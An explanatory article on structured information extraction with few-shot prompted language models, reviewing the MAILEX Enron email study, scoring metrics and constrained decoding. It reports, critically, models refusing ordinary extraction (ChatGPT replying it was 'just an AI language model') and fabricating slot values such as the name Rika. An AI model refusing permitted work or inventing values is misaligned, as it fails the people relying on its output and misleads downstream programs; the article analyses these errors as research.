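# Fabricated and misformatted outputs from few-shot prompted language models in structured information extraction

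## What is template filling, and how is a language model prompted to do it?

Information extraction turns free text into records that a database or another program can use. In template filling, one form of information extraction, every record has the same fixed set of slots, such as the date and place of a meeting, and the extractor searches a text for the value that belongs in each. Programs long did this with hand-written patterns or with models trained on thousands of labeled texts. A developer can now show a large language model a few worked examples and have it fill in the next template without further training. This is quick to set up, but the model may return something other than a filled template, insert a value that the text does not contain, or copy one from a worked example.

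### From a text to a record

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a textbook, illustrates template filling with a news report about air fares. United Airlines said on a Friday that it had raised some fares by $6 per round trip, effective Thursday, and American Airlines matched the increase. Airlines do this often enough to make a template worthwhile. The textbook's template has four slots: the airline that raised fares first, the amount, the effective date, and the airline that followed. The two names and the amount appear word for word in the report, but the date appears only as "Thursday". The filled template has 2006-10-26, which a person or a program has to work out from the date of the report. A correct value therefore cannot always be found by searching the text.

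A fare increase is an event, which in this field means anything one can assign to a point or stretch of time. The words that signal an event are its trigger, and the values that fill its slots are its arguments. *MAILEX* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2023) applied this scheme to about 4,000 emails from the energy company Enron. It defined 10 types of event, such as requesting a meeting or delivering data, with 76 kinds of argument between them. In one of its examples, "Alice has proposed a meeting on Tuesday", the trigger is "proposed a meeting" and the arguments are Alice and Tuesday. Arguments in the dataset average a little over seven words, and a meeting agenda can run to several sentences.

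Their templates are sentences with gaps, called slots. The template for a requested meeting has slots for the trigger, people, time, date, location and agenda. If the email gives no time, the slot's name stays in the sentence as a placeholder. Software often uses a JSON object instead, which is a plain-text list of names and values such as `{"date": "Tuesday", "place": "Room 5"}`. Its slots are called fields, and a schema formally specifies which fields the output must have and the type of each.

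### Labeling words and writing them

One way to fill a template is to label each word of the text. A tagger marks a word B if it begins an argument, I if it continues one, and O if it lies outside any argument. In the phrase "in Room 5", a correct tagger marks "in" as O, "Room" as B because it begins a place, and "5" as I because it continues that place. Srivastava and colleagues built such a tagger from BERT, a language model that turns each word of a text into a list of numbers but does not write text. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on this one task) with about 3,100 labeled emails.

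Except in a few slots with a fixed list of answers, such as whether a reply is positive or negative, the tagger can only answer with words from the email. It cannot report a meeting at 10:00 if the email has no "10:00" in it. The researchers also gave it the earlier emails in each thread, but it labeled only the words of the current one. BERT still made mistakes. In one email, it marked "Will meet upstairs" when the correct trigger was "Will meet".

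A generative model has no such limit. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the August draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a language model as a system that uses the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In their example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Each token therefore depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written. At every step, the program can pick any token in the model's vocabulary, unless software blocks some of them, as in constrained decoding.

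A generative model can still produce words that are not in the source text after it has been trained on the task. Srivastava and colleagues also fine-tuned BART, a model that reads a text and writes a new one, to produce filled templates. From an email containing "we are forwarding electronic copies", BART extracted a trigger that included "forwarding a copies of the letter". The "a" does not appear in the email. The error is harmless, but a tagger could not have made it, because a tagger only labels words already in the text.

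An advantage of generation is that the model can use the meaning of the words in the template. A tagger treats the label "meeting agenda" as an arbitrary code and may need a great many labeled examples to learn what it stands for. When a generative model fills the gap after "to discuss", it can use what it learned in training about what follows that phrase.

### What goes into a few-shot prompt

With a large language model, a developer can skip the extra training and put everything into the prompt, which is the text that the model receives and continues. Jurafsky and Martin explain that this works because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers, so an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Developers strengthen this tendency with instruction tuning, a further round of training on hundreds of thousands of instructions and responses.

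A demonstration is a worked example in the prompt. Few-shot prompting includes a few demonstrations, and zero-shot prompting includes none. Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the January draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, suggest that demonstrations help mainly by showing the task and the layout of the answer. They note that even demonstrations with wrong answers can improve a system's results.

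The prompt that Srivastava and colleagues wrote for their emails starts with an instruction and the empty templates. Five demonstrations follow, each made of the earlier messages in a thread, the current email and the correctly filled templates. Then come the earlier messages and the current email of the case to solve. The prompt breaks off after the words "The filled templates are:", so that the likeliest thing to come next is a filled template. An invented prompt, much shorter, has the same parts:

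| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Fill in the template with values from the current email. If the email gives no value for a slot, leave the name of the slot. |
| Empty template | Meeting on DATE at TIME in PLACE to discuss AGENDA |
| Demonstration | Email: "We will go over the hiring plan on Friday at 3:30 in Room 12." Filled template: Meeting on Friday at 3:30 in Room 12 to discuss the hiring plan |
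| Previous message | "Could we talk about the budget some time this week?" |
| Current input | "Please join us on Tuesday in Room 5 to discuss the budget" |

Everything above the last row of the table is earlier context. The demonstration shows the layout, and the previous message can clarify what the current one is about. In a random sample of 50 emails, Srivastava and colleagues found 11 in which one needed the previous message to determine the event. Only the current input should supply values, but the prompt does not have the table's row divisions. The model receives one long string of tokens, with "Room 12" in one place and "Room 5" in another, and has to work out from the wording which one to use.

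The email experiments used two OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 generation, between March and June 2023. The older, text-davinci-003, was a text-completion model from the InstructGPT family, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. The newer, gpt-3.5-turbo, was a chat model. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down text-davinci-003 on January 4, 2024. The name gpt-3.5-turbo referred to several versions in turn. OpenAI shut down the original version, almost certainly the one used in the experiments, on September 13, 2024. The version that the name referred to in 2026 was scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns. Models that have been shut down are not available through OpenAI's standard interface, so almost nobody can rerun the experiments on the original models, although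 some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

### One email, five outputs

The invented email gives a date, a place and an agenda, and no time. Here are five outputs that a model might return for it:

| Output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Meeting on Tuesday at TIME in Room 5 to discuss the budget | Correct |
| I cannot complete the template because the email gives no time. | Format error |
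| Meeting on Tuesday at 10:00 in Room 5 to discuss the budget | Fabricated value |
| Meeting on Tuesday at TIME in Room 12 to discuss the budget | Copied value |
| Meeting on DATE at Tuesday in Room 5 to discuss the budget | Misplaced value |

The correct output keeps the placeholder TIME, as the instruction asks, so a model that always fills every slot will get this email wrong.

A format error is a departure from the requested structure, whether or not the content is correct. The sentence in the second row is partly right, since the email gives no time. But a calendar program that needs a filled template can't use the sentence, and the date, place and agenda are missing.

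The time 10:00 is a fabricated value. It appears in neither the current input nor the earlier context, and nothing in the prompt supports it. Even if the meeting does start at 10:00, the value is still fabricated, because the model only guessed correctly. A value that can be derived from the text is not fabricated, even if the text never states it. In the airline template, for example, 2006-10-26 appears nowhere in the article but follows from it.

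Room 12 is a copied value because it comes from the earlier context, when only the current input should count. If the output had put the meeting at 3:30, that would also be a copied value, since 3:30 is the time in the demonstration. The same slot, wrongly filled, can therefore hold either kind of error, and identifying which requires checking the whole prompt. Sometimes the source is still unclear. "The budget" appears in both the previous message and the current email, so the output alone doesn't show which one the model drew on, though the value is correct either way.

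In the last row, the model has put "Tuesday" in the time slot and left the date slot empty. The email contains the word, so this is a reading error rather than a fabrication, and a search for unsupported strings would not catch it. A tagger can make the same error as easily as a generative model, by putting the wrong label on the right word. Leaving out a value that the text gives is another kind of error. A single output could also combine errors, such as a fabricated time and a copied room.

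### Precision, recall and F1

To score a system, researchers compare its output with a gold answer, the one that human annotators or the makers of the benchmark have set as correct. For Srivastava and colleagues the annotators were two computer science students, and the dataset kept only those events on whose type both had agreed. The strictest rule of comparison is exact match, which counts a value as correct only if it is identical to the gold answer. From the comparison come two fractions and a way of combining them:

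- Precision is the number of correct values in the output divided by the number of all values in the output.
- Recall is the number of correct values in the output divided by the number of values in the gold answer.
- F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 stays close to the lower of the two fractions. A system with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has a plain average of 0.55, but an F1 of only 0.18. In the email experiments, BART had a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 0.395 at finding triggers, which gives an F1 of 0.505. About seven in ten of the triggers it proposed were right, and it found about four in ten of those the annotators had marked.

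The gold answer for the invented email has three values (Tuesday, Room 5 and the budget). Placeholders do not count. The output with the fabricated time has four values, three of them correct, so its precision is 0.75, its recall is 1.0 and its F1 is 0.86. The output with Room 12 in place of Room 5 has three values, two of them correct, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. The output with "Tuesday" in the wrong slot gets the same scores, so they do not distinguish the copied value from the misplaced one. The sentence of prose has no values to count, so its F1 is 0.

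An output that leaves both the date and the time blank and gets the rest right has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.80. Its F1 is lower than that of the output with the invented time, although many people would rather have an incomplete calendar entry than one with a made-up time.

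## What went wrong when GPT-3.5 filled in templates from emails?

The two GPT-3.5 models filled few slots correctly. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the better one reached an F1 of 0.058 on slot values, compared with about 0.37 for the fine-tuned BERT and BART models of Srivastava and colleagues. The researchers then examined 50 wrong outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and attributed 36% of the errors to fabrication. However, their definition of fabrication was broad enough to include copied values, and the example they printed for it is a format error.

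### The emails and the events

Srivastava and colleagues built the dataset from the inboxes of the 50 Enron users with the most email. They picked 20 to 40 threads at random for each user, leaving out threads with only one email. They published the dataset in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. It has 1,500 threads, with 3,994 emails and 8,966 events. They set aside 150 threads for testing, which contain 391 emails and 958 events, or about two and a half events per email. 68 of the test emails contain no events, so there is nothing to fill in for them.

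Each event type pairs a verb (request, deliver or amend) with a noun (data, meeting or action). "Please send me the summary of our meeting" is a request for data. "Alice will attend the Tuesday Board meeting" delivers meeting data, because it tells the reader who is coming. An event type takes its slots, or arguments, from both its verb and its noun, which is why the ten types have 76 kinds of argument. An amendment has extra slots because it includes both an old value and a new one. If somebody asks to move a meeting from Tuesday to Friday, Tuesday goes into a slot whose name begins with "Context" and Friday into one whose name begins with "Revision".

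Even the fine-tuned models had trouble with these distinctions, mistaking a request for information about an action for a request for the action itself 39% of the time. BERT labeled "will attend the seminar" as news about an action, apparently because it had not learned that a seminar is a kind of meeting. The annotators had some trouble too. When an email announced a to-do list, one labeled it a delivery of data and the other a request for action. Their agreement was good on the words and events they did compare. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79 for triggers with their event types and 0.81 for arguments.

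### What the prompt asked for

The instruction is to extract the events from the email, identify the template for each and fill in the missing information. As printed, it does not specify what to do when a slot has no value, require the email's exact words, or forbid taking values from the earlier emails. A model could learn these rules only from the demonstrations.

GPT-3.5 had a lot to learn from five demonstrations. The paper's appendix has more than 30 template sentences for the ten event types, because the wording depends on the case. A promise to send a file, a refusal and an unsure reply each have their own sentence, and so does every meeting detail that someone might add or change. The researchers chose demonstrations that together covered all the event types and arguments, but a model would still have seen some slots filled only once or twice.

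They also limited each answer to 300 tokens. By a rough count, a typical filled template takes about 70 tokens, including its unused placeholders, so an answer had room for about four events. Even a model that made no mistakes could have run out of space on an email with six requests.

### Scores with and without the trigger

The researchers tested each model in two ways. In the end-to-end test, the model had to find the events, mark their triggers and fill the slots. In the other test, the model was given the correct event type and trigger and only had to fill the slots. The table gives F1 for argument classification, which counts a value as correct if it at least partially matches the gold answer and is in the right slot.

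| Model | Preparation | End to end | Correct trigger supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Fine-tuned | 0.368 | 0.651 |
| BART | Fine-tuned | 0.363 | 0.560 |
| text-davinci-003 | Five demonstrations | 0.058 | 0.338 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Five demonstrations | 0.048 | 0.211 |

Supplying the trigger raised text-davinci-003's score almost sixfold and gpt-3.5-turbo's more than fourfold, while BERT's less than doubled. Much of the GPT-3.5 models' difficulty in the end-to-end test therefore came from identifying the trigger, before they filled any slot. The guidelines told annotators to mark the shortest run of words that signals the event, and a model's trigger had to match theirs exactly. BERT had about 3,100 emails to learn this convention from, but the GPT-3.5 models had only five, and the printed instruction does not mention it. The scores of 0.058 and 0.048 are therefore poor evidence about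 invented facts, since a model can score this low by choosing "Please send me" where the annotators chose "Please send".

The scores with the trigger supplied are better evidence about slot filling. In this test, text-davinci-003 still scored 0.22 below BART and 0.31 below BERT, and gpt-3.5-turbo scored lower still. All the models struggled most with long arguments that are not names, such as a description of a meeting's purpose. The researchers drew their sample of errors from this test, so a wrongly chosen trigger can't explain any of them.

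### The 50 errors

They picked 50 wrong predictions by gpt-3.5-turbo at random and sorted the errors in the slot values into five categories:

| Category | Share of errors | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong but real | 42% | The value is in the email but does not belong in the slot, such as the wrong person as a meeting's attendee |
| Fabricated | 36% | The value is wrong and is not in the email |
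| Correct but reworded | 8% | The value means the right thing but is not an exact copy |
| Extra | 8% | The model filled a slot that should have stayed empty |
| Missing | 6% | The model left out a value that the email gives |

If each prediction got one label, as the round percentages suggest, the counts are 21, 18, 4, 4 and 3.

These are shares of the errors, so the 36% figure does not mean that gpt-3.5-turbo made up 36% of its answers. The researchers did not publish how many of all the values it produced were fabricated, so the overall fabrication rate can't be calculated from these shares.

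The sample is also small, at 50 cases. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 50% for the share of fabrications and about 29% to 56% for the share of wrong but real values. These intervals overlap too much to tell which kind of error was more common, but both were frequent and the other three kinds were much rarer.

The table's category for wrong but real values includes both harmless and misleading errors. The printed example comes from an email in which Laura Giambrone has discovered a gas balance on a contract. The gold answer puts her name in the person slot and the rest of the sentence in the action slot, while gpt-3.5-turbo put her name in both. That record is clumsy but wouldn't mislead anyone, whereas a wrong attendee in a calendar entry could, and it falls into the same 42%.

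The reworded values are even less serious errors. In one email, the sender asks Shelley, "Can I come to your office at 3:30?" The annotators marked "your office" and the model wrote "Shelley's office". The model's version is arguably better for a database, since "your" means little outside the email, but it counted as an error because the benchmark requires the sender's own words.

### What the researchers called fabrication

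The researchers counted a value as fabricated if it appeared in neither the instructions nor the current email. This definition doesn't cover the rest of the prompt, so a name the model copied from an earlier message in the thread would count as fabricated. Removing the earlier messages would prevent this kind of copying, but it wouldn't stop the model from producing names that were never in the prompt.

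The printed example of fabrication is a format error. Eric writes, "How about we all go to dinner at Mark's on Sunday night?" The gold answer has five values, including Mark's as the place and Sunday as the date. The output of gpt-3.5-turbo begins with the correct trigger, then departs from the template with the false statement that "there is no trigger or context in the email". Those words are not Eric's, but they add no invented person, place or time to the record. A program that checks whether the slots are there would reject this output at once, while a made-up restaurant would be harder to detect.

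It is unknown how many of the 18 are like this, because the researchers printed only one example per category, and this one may not be typical. But they presumably chose it as a good illustration, which suggests that whoever did the sorting checked whether the words came from the email and did not treat broken templates separately.

Another value that seems invented appears in an output the researchers did not class as fabricated. An email signed JD asks, "Where is the website for ERCOT?", referring to the operator of the electricity grid for most of Texas. Apart from the trigger, the annotators marked only the website. The output from gpt-3.5-turbo also lists JD as the website's owner and Rika as the recipient of the request. The researchers classed this error as extra arguments and explained that in all such cases the model had added the sender. That explains JD but not Rika, whose name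 does not appear in the email as printed.

There are several places it could have come from:

- An earlier email in the thread may mention Rika, perhaps as the person JD was writing to. The name would then be a copied value.
- One of the demonstrations may contain it. The researchers printed only parts of two of the five, and Rika is not in those parts. This too would be copying.
- The model may have met the name in training. The Enron emails are public, and OpenAI could have included them.
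- The model may have made it up.

The thread seems the most likely source of the name Rika, which would be an unlikely guess for someone in the American energy business. In the second demonstration, the sender asks Ernesto for some information, and the filled template names Ernesto as the person asked. A model following that pattern would need a similar name, which JD's short email doesn't include. This is an inference from one output, but the researchers released the dataset, so anyone who finds JD's thread can check whether Rika is in it.

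This choice affects the count of fabrications. Under the researchers' definition, Rika would be a fabrication if the name appears in neither the instructions nor JD's email, but it is counted as an extra argument. The true number could be lower than 18 if other cases resemble Eric's dinner or involve copying from the thread, or slightly higher if some of the four extra arguments are fabrications.

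### Errors in the placeholders

The five categories cover only the values. In a separate sample, the researchers looked at the slots gpt-3.5-turbo should have left alone and found three kinds of mistake. The model added placeholders that the template does not have, dropped existing ones, and borrowed others from the template of another event type.

The email to Shelley shows two of these problems at once. Its template is for changing the time of a meeting and includes the slots "Context: Meeting Name" and "Context: Meeting Agenda", both of which should have stayed empty. GPT-3.5 changed the first to "Meeting Name", the slot's name in the template for requesting a new meeting, and dropped the second along with the words "to discuss" before it. It also left out the participant whom the annotators marked. The researchers used this output to illustrate a reworded value, which it does, but it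 has at least three other faults.

Placeholder errors add no false information about the email, and a person reading the output would hardly notice them, but they are more serious for a program. If a program recognizes an empty slot by looking for the exact string "Context: Meeting Name" and finds "Meeting Name" instead, it may store that as the name of the meeting. The result is a false value in a slot the model had left unfilled. It is not clear from the researchers' account whether their scoring script did this, but it would explain why they gave placeholders such weight in comparing the two models.

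### The older model did better

The researchers report that text-davinci-003 rarely fabricated arguments and made far fewer mistakes with placeholders than GPT-3.5. They attribute its higher score mainly to the placeholders but give no counts to support this. When both models had the correct trigger, text-davinci-003 led by 0.127. An unknown but probably large part of that lead reflects how well each model kept to the template, and accuracy in extracting information from the emails may account for less of it.

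The paper prints both models' outputs for the same five emails:

| Email | gpt-3.5-turbo | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Laura Giambrone's discovery | Repeats her name in the action | Cuts off the end of the action |
| Dinner at Mark's | Abandons the template | Omits Mark's and gives "How does that sound?" as the agenda |
| Shelley's office | Rewords the place, drops a slot and renames others | Adds an agenda item and loses the new time |
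| ERCOT website | Names JD as owner and Rika as the person asked | Names JD as the person asked |
| Draft of a quarterly letter | Omits the attached file's name and most of the description | Omits the file's name and part of the description |

The older model made at least one error in each of the five emails. In the ERCOT email, it listed JD as both the person asking and the person being asked. Its wrong values are nearly always words from the email put in the wrong place, and only gpt-3.5-turbo invented the name Rika. The researchers chose these emails to illustrate the newer model's errors, so they don't allow a fair comparison, although they fit the general description.

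This was awkward for users in 2023, because OpenAI was promoting the newer model, which powered ChatGPT, and it was worse at keeping to a template. A prompt that stops where the filled template should start may suit a text-completion model better than a chat model, which could explain the result. The output for Eric's dinner invitation reads like a reply telling someone that their request is impossible. The study did not test this explanation, and the two models also differed in other ways.

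### Two meanings of "Context"

The prompt uses the label "Context:" in two ways, which may have made copying more likely. In every demonstration, "Context:" introduces the earlier emails and "Current Email:" introduces the one to work on. But "Context:" is also part of many slot names, where it was meant to mark the old value in an amendment. It even appears in the template for requesting data, where nothing is being amended. In that template, the data "is requested from" a slot called "Context: Request members".

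The prompt puts "Context:" above a string of old messages, so a reader might take the word "context" in the slot's name as a direction to look there for the person asked. If Rika came from an earlier email, this is one way it could have happened. It would also fit the output for Shelley, where some placeholders have lost the word "context" and others have kept it.

All of this is inference, since the researchers did not discuss the double use or try a different label. The demonstrations also count against it to some extent, because they show many slots with the prefix left empty, and the first demonstration has nothing after the "Context:" label for earlier emails. Renaming the slots and running the emails again would be an easy test, but it would have to use other models because the originals have been retired. A null result with a better model would not show how gpt-3.5-turbo had processed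 the label.

### Cut threads and a single prompt

Both GPT-3.5 models accepted about 4,000 tokens, and some prompts were longer. The researchers say in the main text that they pruned the email thread for some test cases, but the appendix describes cutting the input from the left. If a prompt started with the instruction and the templates, a cut from the left would remove those first. The model would then have had to fill in templates that appeared only in the demonstrations, which might by itself produce missing and borrowed placeholders.

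The more natural reading is that the thread was pruned, which would remove some of the history but leave the templates intact. Under either reading, the number of affected test cases is not reported, and it may not be small. If the prompt included every variant of the templates, a rough count suggests they would fill more than half the available space before the first demonstration.

The researchers also reported results for only one prompt design, without varying its wording, demonstrations or format, so the scores don't show how much of the error was due to the models' limits and how much to the prompt. An instruction to leave empty slots as they are, or to take values only from the current email, might have prevented some of the errors. They did remove the earlier emails from the input to BERT and BART, and both models did worse. The same test on gpt-3.5-turbo would have helped identify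 copied values, because any name that disappeared from the output would probably have been copied from the earlier emails.

### Later work on the same problem

Scores for newer models on these emails are hard to find. Two of the researchers returned to event extraction with other data. In *Instruction-Tuning LLMs for Event Extraction with Annotation Guidelines*, Srivastava, Pati and Yao (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on two standard event datasets, ACE05 and RichERE. They dismissed prompting proprietary models as less accurate and too expensive for complex tasks, but the examples they cited, including the email study, were all from 2023, so the verdict applies to models of that period.

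Their new setup avoids several of the difficulties of the email prompt. The model gets one event type at a time, so it need not choose from a long list of templates. It writes its answer as Python code, and running that code can reveal missing or unknown fields. If the text has no event of that type, the correct answer is an empty list. The email prompt did not clearly allow the model to return a valid answer when there was nothing to extract.

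For each training example, the researchers added 15 cases in which the event type did not occur in the text, so the correct answer was empty. On ACE05, this raised F1 for argument classification from 0.30 to 0.62. On RichERE, it raised F1 only from 0.25 to 0.32, but the score reached 0.57 when the prompt also included written guidelines for each event type, which GPT-4o had drafted from examples of texts with and without the event. These scores are not comparable with those from the emails, because the texts and event types are different and the model had been trained on the task. They suggest that some wrong extractions come from models seeing too few cases where the correct answer is empty. The GPT-3.5 models had little chance to see such cases, because they were given only five demonstrations, all chosen to cover as many slots as possible.

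## How do outputs break the requested format, and can the format be enforced?

Models break the requested format in several ways. For example, gpt-3.5-turbo answered Eric's dinner invitation with a comment instead of a filled template. Developers can now prevent most format errors with constrained decoding, which lets a model write only what a schema allows. This controls the output's structure but does not check whether a value is in the text. If the schema has no way to record a missing value, constrained decoding can force the model to fabricate one.

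### What a program meets in the output

A program has to parse the output into fields and values before it can use them, and JSON has strict punctuation rules. One missing bracket can make a whole record unreadable. So can a quotation mark inside a value, because the parser reads it as the end of the value unless it is escaped with a backslash. Wiest, Ferber and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-preserving large language models for structured medical information retrieval*, found missing brackets and unescaped characters when they asked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, for JSON records of symptoms in 500 patient histories. They then enforced the format with software instead of relying on the prompt alone.

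Newer models make such errors too, though not often. Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, had OpenAI's o4-mini read 3,347 articles and extract experiments on cold spraying, a way of building up metal parts from powder. They could not parse the output for 37 articles, or about 1%. Some outputs had misplaced braces or missing delimiters, and others broke off at the length limit. The longest outputs failed most often, so the affected articles tended to be those with the most to extract. When people labeled the 37 articles by hand, they found 261 experiments in 33 of them, about eight per article, which is twice the average in the finished dataset.

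An output can also parse as JSON but have the wrong keys (field names). The cold-spray schema grew to 144 fields, and o4-mini sometimes wrote `Laser_PWR_Value` for `Laser_Power_Value`, or `_Microhardness_Value` for `Deposit_Microhardness_Value`. A program looking for the correct key won't find it and may treat the value as missing. Price and colleagues wrote a script that compared each unexpected key with the missing ones and renamed it to match if their similarity was at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. This repaired the records from 36 articles.

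Another 40 articles still had missing or unexpected keys, and people relabeled them. A missing key is hard to interpret, because the article may not give the value or the model may have missed it. The content was often wrong in these articles too. Eight of them had no experiment that belonged in the dataset. In the other 32, the model had found 205 of the 327 experiments that people found (63%), compared with 86% in a random sample of articles that had passed all the checks.

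Other outputs have the right structure but a value in the wrong notation. *A Preliminary Evaluation of ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue Understanding* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the January 30, 2023 version of ChatGPT on conversations about bookings and on commands to voice assistants. When one user wrote, "I want the train to leave at 5 p.m.", ChatGPT returned "at 5 p.m." instead of the gold answer, "5 p.m." A person would accept the extra word, but a timetable program might not.

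In another conversation, the user had no preference among attractions and asked for the address of any one. ChatGPT correctly recorded that the area did not matter, but it also added a slot for the attraction's name and filled it with `<unknown>`, a value the benchmark does not have. A program without a rule for this value might search for an attraction called "<unknown>", much as an altered placeholder in the email experiments could end up as the name of a meeting.

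Finally, the model may reply to the input in prose instead of extracting a record from it. In one case, a user asked for rooms for eight people and a reference number. The correct output was a single line with the number of guests, but ChatGPT replied that it could not provide a booking reference because it was "just an AI language model". Some of the cold-spray outputs also opened with a phrase such as "I'd be happy to" and contained no extraction.

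Pan and colleagues gave one example of each behavior but no counts, so it is unclear how common the behaviors were. ChatGPT's scores suggest that format was only part of the problem. On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, its slot F1 was 0.157, compared with 0.557 for text-davinci-003, the older model that also did better on the emails. On SNIPS, the set of voice commands, ChatGPT's F1 was 0.258 when the prompt listed only slot names and 0.582 when it also gave sample values for each slot. Many of the SNIPS errors therefore probably came from slot names that did not make clear which values to extract. In conversations of more than ten turns, ChatGPT also sometimes lost track of the first prompt, which contained the format rules, because of its input length limit.

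### How software blocks invalid tokens

A developer can ask for a format in the prompt, check the output and try again if it is wrong. Constrained decoding prevents the error while the model is writing. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe a loop that nearly all such software shares:

1. Before the model starts, the software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every string the schema permits.
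2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
3. A parser takes the output so far and works out which tokens could come next under the grammar. After `{"date"`, for example, it allows a colon but not a closing brace.
4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
5. It picks a token, adds it to the output and returns to step 2, until the record is complete.

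After rescaling, the probability of an allowed token t is p(t) / S, where p(t) is the model's original probability for t and S is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens.

The method needs no retraining and works with any way of picking tokens, but it needs the model's full set of token probabilities. According to *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), OpenAI's interface did not provide these at the time. Srivastava and colleagues therefore could not have used the method to enforce their email templates on GPT-3.5.

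Enforcing a format now adds little time with the right tool. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two tools on five small models. XGrammar prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by less than 4%. Outlines took two to five seconds per schema on average, and almost 20 for the most complex one. Enforcement can also save time, because at many points the grammar allows only one continuation, such as the rest of a field's name, and a tool called Guidance writes those tokens without running the model. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, Guidance cut the typical time per token from about 16 milliseconds to between 6 and 10.

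### A required field and no value

The invented email from earlier, "Please join us on Tuesday in Room 5 to discuss the budget", gives no time for the meeting. Suppose the schema requires a time field and accepts only clock times in it. The model has written the record as far as `"time": ` and now has to supply the value. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each possible value as one token. The model gives a probability of 0.7 to null, the JSON value for "nothing here".

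| Next value | Model's own probability | Schema forbids null | Schema allows null |
|---|---|---|---|
| null | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| "10:00" | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| "9:00" | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.1 |

If the schema forbids null, the software removes the correct answer, which had 70% of the probability, and divides the other two probabilities by 0.3. The record will then contain either 10:00 or 9:00, both of which are fabricated. Enforcing the schema therefore raises the chance of a fabricated value from 30% to 100%, and a format check will not catch the error because the record is valid.

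Making the field nullable, so that it accepts either a time or null, makes the correct answer possible but doesn't change the model's probabilities. A program that always picks the most likely token will then return null, but one that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will still return a made-up time in 30% of cases. If the model had instead given null a probability of 0.4 and "10:00" a probability of 0.5, the first program would return "10:00" even though null was allowed.

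If a field accepts any text, the model can indicate that a value is missing even without null, by writing "not stated" or returning an empty string. The program then has to recognize all these variants, which is the same problem as with `<unknown>`. Restricting the format to exclude "at 5 p.m." also excludes these improvised answers, so allowing null becomes more important as the format gets stricter.

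Some software has made this easy to overlook. When OpenAI introduced its strict mode in 2024, the developer Simon Willison noted that a schema had to list every key as required. A required key can still be nullable, but the developer has to think of making it so. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, describes a similar rule for schemas defined as Java classes. Anthropic's Java software marks every field in them as required, even where the developer has specified otherwise.

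### What the model providers guarantee

*Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced an OpenAI mode that guarantees output will match a given schema. The company's earlier JSON mode was meant to produce valid JSON but did not guarantee any particular schema. In OpenAI's tests on complex schemas, gpt-4o-2024-08-06 followed the schema every time with the new mode, while the older gpt-4-0613 scored less than 40%. OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better, in addition to blocking tokens that would break the schema. Anthropic added the feature to its Claude models in late 2025 and likewise promises valid JSON, the right type for each field and no missing required fields.

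These promises are about the output's structure. OpenAI's guide to the feature, *Structured outputs*, tells developers not to worry about the model "hallucinating an invalid enum value", meaning a value outside a fixed list of permitted answers. If the list is "morning, afternoon, evening", the model can't return "midnight", but it can return "morning" for an email that gives no time.

The first examples in the two guides do not handle missing values. OpenAI's example turns "Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday" into a calendar event with a name, a date and a list of participants. Anthropic's example extracts a customer's name, email address and two other details from a message. None of the fields is nullable, which causes no problem here because the sample texts contain everything the schemas ask for. But a developer who applies the calendar schema to an email without a date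 will still get text in the date field.

A user of OpenAI's developer forum had this problem in April 2026, when meaningless input produced records full of invented data. The reply, reposted as *Structured output generating meaningless data* (2026), is forum advice, not official documentation. It explains that the model must put some text in a required text field even when the input provides none. It suggests making the extracted fields nullable and adding a status field where the model can report that it had too little information. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* describes the same problem in a program that reads receipts but is given a photograph of an elephant. BoundaryML, which offers a rival tool, argues that the model should be free to reply in plain text that the image is not a receipt. A status field would allow the same answer within the schema.

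An enforced schema deals with the format errors described above as follows:

| Format error | With an enforced schema |
|---|---|
| Output does not parse | Prevented, unless the output reaches its length limit |
| Wrong or missing keys | Prevented, if the schema lists the keys as required and forbids others |
| Value in the wrong notation | Prevented only if the schema specifies the notation |
| Prose in place of a record | Prevented, except when the model refuses for safety reasons |

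OpenAI's guide lists refusals and length limits as exceptions to schema enforcement, so a cold-spray record that broke off in the middle would also have done so under an enforced schema.

The guarantee also depends on whether the software supports the schema, and no tool supports every feature of JSON Schema, the standard language for writing schemas. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 schemas from real software projects and tried them on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. Without enforcement, the model produced valid output for 65% of the schemas in an easy set and 13% in a hard one. With Guidance, the best of the open tools on these two sets, the shares rose to 86% and 41%. Most of the remaining failures on the hard set were schemas that Guidance could not process. OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the hard schemas but produced valid output for all the ones it accepted.

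A tool can also accept a schema and then fail to enforce part of it, which is harder to notice than rejecting the schema outright. Geng and colleagues checked for this with an official test suite that covers 45 features of JSON Schema. XGrammar allowed some invalid output for 38 of the features, and Guidance for one. These figures are from January 2025, and the tools may have improved since.

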